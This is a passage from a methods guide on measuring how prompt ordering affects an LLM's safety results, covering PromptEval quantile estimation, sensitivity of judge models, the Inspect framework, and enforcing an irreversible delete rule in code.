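When there are too many prompts to test fully, PromptEval can estimate how the scores vary across all of them. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, treat the test as a grid with one row per prompt version and one column per request. Applied to the firm's 24 orders and 100 requests, with a budget of 400 runs, it works like this:

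- The program picks the order with the fewest runs so far. Among the requests it hasn't yet tried in that order, it picks one with the fewest runs. By the end, each order has about 17 requests and each request has appeared in about 4 orders.
- It gives each order i a score θᵢ for how favourable it is, and each request j a difficulty βⱼ. The probability that the request passes in that order is 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ))).
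- It fits all these numbers to the 400 results by logistic regression, which takes seconds on a laptop.
- For each order, it combines the observed results with predictions for the missing ones. If an order passed 14 of 17 requests and the average prediction for the other 83 is 0.85, its estimated pass rate is (14 + 83 × 0.85) / 100, or about 85%.
- It sorts the 24 estimates and reads off the quantiles.

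The method works because each result gives information about both an order and a request, so an order that happened to get hard requests isn't underrated. Maia Polo and colleagues tested it on 15 open models with 100 templates for the MMLU exam. It estimated the quantiles accurately with about as many evaluations as it takes to test two templates in full. Versions that also used features of each template, such as the presence of colons, generally did better. For an order test, the position of each block would be an obvious feature to use.

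PromptEval shouldn't be relied on alone for safety, for two reasons. Estimating the median took only about 200 runs, but the extreme quantiles, which matter most to a safety tester, took more. The formula also assumes that a bad order makes every request harder by the same amount, so it can't represent an order that causes failures only when, for example, the request mentions invoices. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern, with different requests failing in different forms. The firm could use PromptEval to find the orders it estimates to be worst, then run all 100 requests in those orders.

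*ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many prompt versions a test needs. It runs a reference model on 100 versions, draws smaller sets from them, and looks for the smallest size at which at least 90% of the draws come within one percentage point of the full result. The number found with Llama-3.1-8B was a safe upper limit for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, so a small model can be used for the 100-version run. This saves little computation for someone who tests only one small model. The software package *N²* (2025) fills gaps in the same MMLU data using results from similar models and tasks, which helps only if the tester already has results for several models.

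### Allow for errors by the judge

A program can recognise a delete command, but grading free-text answers usually requires a judge model, whose own prompt can change the result. Zhang (2026) tested this in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* by having one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the same answers from six models under 12 versions of its instructions. The judge called between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's answers harmful, depending on the version. Rewording the instructions while keeping the same structure and kind of role description moved that figure by up to 20.1 percentage points. The share of GPT-4.1's answers called harmful varied by only 2.1 points across all 12 versions.

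Most of this variation came from copyright requests, which have debatable answers. They made up a quarter of the test, and their harmful rate varied by 39.6 points across the judge prompts. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points. The study has no human labels, so it can't show which judge prompt is right. The variation on copyright requests is a good reason to use test requests with a clear pass or fail.

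Rewording a judge model's prompt reveals inconsistency that repeating the same prompt doesn't. JudgeSense, which now covers 25 judges, asks each one for a verdict twice in the same words and then in different words. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 judge repeated its verdict on factual accuracy 99.8% of the time when the words were the same, but only 88.4% when they changed. Rewording reduced consistency about three times as much for ratings from 1 to 5 as for yes-or-no verdicts on accuracy. Merging the ratings into "high" and "low" removed almost 60% of that loss, so a judge should give a yes-or-no verdict where possible.

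Judge errors can shrink the firm's measured spread and raise its flip rate. Suppose a judge misses 10% of unsafe replies and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, whatever the order. True unsafe rates of 20% and 8% would then appear as 22% and about 12%, so the spread shrinks from 12 points to about 10. If the judge's errors are independent, about 9.5% of requests whose replies are safe in both orders will still get different verdicts (2 × 0.05 × 0.95). A high flip rate with a small spread may therefore come from the judge rather than the model.

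Adding judges can help more than adding requests. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, attributed 73% of the uncertainty in a safety test of 141 replies to differences connected with the choice of judge. Using three judges and three judge prompts cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost, while a design at 120 times the cost reduced it by only another 5%. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) explains more generally that if a judge favours one system's answers, testing more items doesn't remove that bias.

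Messing found that the wording of the judge's prompt had almost no effect by itself, which seems to contradict Zhang. A possible explanation is that rewording pushes different judges in different directions, so the changes partly cancel when a panel shares the work. Messing did find that the effect of wording depended on the judge, and this interaction accounted for 12.4% of the uncertainty. Zhang's main experiment used a single judge, so no changes could cancel, and the same is true of a local test with one judge.

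The firm should choose the judge model and its prompt before the test, keep both unchanged, and not tell the judge which order produced a reply. A person should then label a sample of replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. Zhou and colleagues did this for 185 replies and found a kappa of 0.86 for unsafe answers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In the example with 100 requests, a person could also read both replies to each of the 18 requests where the verdict changed, which takes less than an hour.

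### Use existing tools

The most useful starting point is Inspect, an open-source testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It can run local models, log every prompt and reply, and run an agent's tools inside a container. Its "epochs" setting repeats each request a chosen number of times. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* describes a collection of ready-made tests for Inspect.

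Other tools cover single steps of the procedure:

| Tool | What it covers | What the tester still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Running, repeating and logging tests, including tests of agents | Write each order as a separate prompt |
| Unitxt | Producing many formats of the same structured task | Check that the formats mean the same |
| PromptEval, also part of Microsoft's PromptBench | Estimating quantiles from part of the grid | Run the worst orders in full |
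| JudgeSense | Testing a judge with reworded instructions | Check the judge on the tester's own replies |

Lior and colleagues used Unitxt to build their prompt versions. Unitxt and PromptBench were available by 2024, so a tester should check that the current releases work with their engine. The McNemar test and the Holm correction need only a few lines of code or a spreadsheet.

### Act on an effect

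If order 1 fails more often than order 2, the obvious fix is to switch to order 2. The firm can also move the rule closer to the request or repeat it after the last document or tool result. Results from other models are only a rough guide to which change will work, so the firm needs to test each option on its own model.

Choosing the order with the best score is risky when the scores are close. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) tested a fixed set of prompts repeatedly and found that their ranking changed considerably with the random seed and the choice of test items, especially when there were few items. In a test of 24 orders, chance has probably helped raise the best score and lower the worst.

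This is why the firm set aside 100 requests at the start. Developers of automatic prompt search take the same precaution. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), for example, scores its final prompts on items that the search never used. The firm should run both the old and the new prompt on the fresh requests, because the old one may also do better on them than it did on the earlier requests. This is a single planned comparison, so it needs no correction for multiple comparisons. If 14 requests fail only with the old prompt and 2 only with the new one, p is about 0.004.

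Even a successful retest leaves some risk, since 100 clean runs can't rule out an unsafe rate of 2 or 3%. For an action that the firm can't undo, the code should enforce the rule, because its checks work the same way in all 24 orders. When the employee confirms a file, the software adds its full path to a list that the model can't edit. The delete function refuses any file that isn't on this list. It can also move files to a recycle bin for 30 days instead of erasing them.

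The tester should try the code with the worst prompt found, and include a few commands with misspelled paths, links to other folders and several files at once. When the text of an answer could itself cause harm, as with medical advice, there is no such simple check, and the firm would have to rely on an output filter or a person who reads the answer first.

A short version of the test is worth repeating whenever the model file, engine, template or settings change. It can use just the usual order, the worst order and a few dozen requests.
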